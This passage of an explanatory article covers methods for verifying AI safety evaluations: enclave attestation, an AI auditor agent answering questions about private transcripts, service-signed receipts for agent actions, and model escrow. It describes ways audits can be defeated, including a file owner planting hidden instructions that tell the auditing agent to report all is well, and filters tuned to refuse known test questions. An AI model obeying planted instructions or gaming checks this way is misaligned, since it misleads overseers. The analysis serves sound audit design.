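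An attestation wouldn't show how many other runs there had been. A developer could test 20 variants in 20 genuine enclaves and publish one attestation. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave send its result to a public log, but their security analysis excludes attacks that block communication, which the host could do because it controls the enclave's network connection. To count the runs, an outside party would have to issue a ticket before each launch, as in *ClaimReceipt*, and the enclave would have to be unable to start without one.

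New legal duties will make such records more useful. According to MINT Research, a law signed in Illinois in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries.

### Two matching records of one audit

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an auditor in the enclave instead of the model under test. The auditor is an AI agent that reads private files and answers an outsider's questions about them with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The invented evaluator could let such an agent read its 1,024 transcripts. A journalist could then ask, "Did the model give substantial help in any run labelled as a refusal?" and get an answer without seeing the transcripts.

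Before the audit begins, the owner of the files hashes each one and signs the list. It also issues a signed ticket that limits the number of questions. The agent then requests files through a simple interface, and both sides keep a running hash of their conversation:

$$H_0 = H(F \,\|\, T), \qquad H_i = H(H_{i-1} \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, a_i).$$

Here $F$ is the digest of the file list, $T$ is the ticket, $q_i$ is the agent's $i$-th request and $a_i$ is the owner's reply. Both sides sign the current value each time they communicate, and the two values must match. If the owner sends a file that doesn't match the list, the agent aborts the audit. At the end of each question the owner signs the hash and the verdict, which makes it hard to claim later that the agent saw something else.

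The limit of 40 questions per session also limits what the outsider can learn. Each answer has four possible values and so carries at most 2 bits, for a total of at most 80 bits per session. Rowstron argues that this is too little to extract a 256-bit key, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits. Even 40 answers could damage a private benchmark, because a developer could ask whether each of 40 suspected questions was in it.

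Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers and their public code, treating the code as private. For each paper, the agent judged whether the code implemented the paper and whether the code had produced the paper's results. Of the 42 answers, 37 were "yes", as expected, and Rowstron found on inspection that the other five seemed correct too. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". An audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

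The agent was less consistent on three vaguer questions, about whether the code was complete, whether it was of production quality and whether its cryptography was correct. None of these depends on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He puts this at less than 20%, which is true of all 105 answers in the experiment. Whether an answer counts as "substantial help" is also a matter of judgment, so a journalist should probably ask such a question more than once.

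Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware features, so his experiment simulated the enclave and its attestation. The agent also sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an outside model, because the small models that fit inside an enclave performed worse. A safety evaluator that did the same would send its transcripts to an AI company, possibly the one it was evaluating.

A dishonest owner could also hide instructions in the files telling the agent to report that all is well. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, but argues that the owner would have to plant the text before the audit and sign a record showing that the agent had read it. That should deter a company that expects a court to examine the record. But the full log is encrypted to the owner's key, so only the owner can open the outsider's copy. The signed hashes also start from whatever files the owner supplied, and an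 agent reading invented transcripts might find nothing wrong.

### Receipts from the service that receives an action

An AI agent acts mostly by sending requests to other software, such as a payment service or a code repository. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving each request sign a receipt for it. The agent and the company running it would never hold the signing key, so they couldn't forge a receipt or alter one unnoticed. Figuera compares this with a notary, who witnesses an event without being a party to it.

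In his protocol, Sello, each receipt contains hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and whether the action succeeded. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log. To prevent the agent from redirecting receipts by giving the service a false encryption key, the protocol includes the owner's key in the signed token that authorises the agent to use the service.

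The receipts require little computation or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a receipt took up 467 bytes, and a service could create one in about 0.45 milliseconds. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in 32 seconds. These times exclude the delay in sending receipts to a public log.

Outsiders could not tell how many requests Panossian had sent to OpenAI in his study, a problem that receipts could help with. If a developer signed a receipt for every request to its API, an auditor could compare the receipts with the evaluator's transcripts and look for missing runs. Sello leaves a hash of the authorisation token unencrypted, so even a reader could count the receipts for one token. The evaluator would have to name the token in its manifest, and the developer would have to confirm that the evaluator had no others.

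Signed receipts work best when the service issuing them has no stake in the result. A developer testing its own model would be signing receipts for itself. Agent evaluations also tend to use simulated services inside the evaluator's test environment, so the evaluator would be signing those receipts. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest and acknowledges that his protocol can't expose a service that colludes with the agent's operator.

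Missing receipts are another difficulty. An agent that does its damage without contacting a participating service leaves no receipt. The log's operator could also return only 10 of the 20 receipts it holds, and all 10 would pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log or publishing each receipt in several logs. Services have little reason to take part, however, and he puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

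### Chip makers, enclave attacks and the order of events

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. *Double Blind Evals* argues that the manufacturer and the cloud provider would have to collude to defeat the protection, and that most users can consider this unlikely. This argument is weaker when one company fills more than one role, as in the Attestable Audits prototype, where Amazon ran the cloud and supplied the secure hardware.

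Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers. Faking a result would then require defeating all of them, but the model's weights and the test questions would leak if even one failed. If each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of being insecure, there is about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are insecure, but a 14% chance that at least one is. Developers and regulators may therefore disagree about whether to add a second system.

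Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite active interference, tricks that make two memory addresses refer to the same place, and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. Because an attestation identifies the software and firmware versions, users can reject versions with known flaws. Rejecting them protects future tests but can't undo earlier leaks of weights or questions. Old attestations also remain in doubt, since an attacker may have known about a flaw before it became public.

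Zero-knowledge proofs of inference avoid having to trust a chip. The developer commits to the model's weights and proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. Rowstron writes that such proofs suit exact mathematical statements, so they couldn't show, for example, whether an answer was harmful.

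Even perfect hardware or mathematics would not prevent mistakes in how people organise an audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* lists several such gaps, including audits that reveal the test data before the company has committed to a model. A developer that already had the invented evaluator's 1,024 requests could add a filter that refused exactly those requests. The enclave would then correctly measure the model with its filter and sign a refusal rate of 100%.

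To prevent this, the developer should commit to the complete system before anyone chooses or reveals the questions. Keeping the questions secret, as the double-blind pilot set out to do, gives similar protection while they stay secret. Schnabl and colleagues used public benchmarks in their prototype, so their attestations couldn't show whether Llama's developer had trained on the questions.

### Putting the tested model in escrow

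A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong would eventually let outsiders repeat a developer's evaluations. The developer would publish a hash identifying each model and run the evaluations for its system card in an enclave that recorded them. It would also place the model in escrow, where someone else would hold a copy for later release. After the release, anyone could hash the model to confirm that it was the one in the system card, then run the evaluations again.

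Repeating the test is a stronger check than opening old transcripts, because it doesn't depend on which runs the developer selected. If the developer had published the highest of 20 scores, a repeat would probably produce a lower one.

Developers would first need, among other things, an agreed way to identify everything that affects an answer, including the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters. They could hash each part separately and combine the hashes in a tree, so that readers could see when a company had changed a filter but not the model. The hashing itself is easy, since at the speed Dhekne measured, it would take about 51 minutes for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

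The enclave would also have to be large enough for a frontier model, and *Double Blind Evals* lists clusters of many GPUs as future work. To check that the product runs the tested model, customers would need an attestation with each answer, as in the third stage of Attestable Audits. Tests of agents would need a preserved copy of the websites and tools the agent used, since a model can't repeat the same run if the websites or tools have changed.

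The escrow holder would need proof that it had received the right model. The enclave that ran the tests could provide this by encrypting the weights itself and signing a statement that the encrypted copy matched the tested model. Several organisations could each hold part of the decryption key, so none could release or leak the model alone.

The release is the hardest part to justify for the models that most need checking. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after its developer stops selling it, and anyone with the weights could try to remove its safeguards. The developer might also still use parts of the design in newer products. The escrow holder could instead let approved auditors run new tests on such a model in an enclave and publish the results, but readers would have to rely on the auditors' choice of tests and on the hardware.
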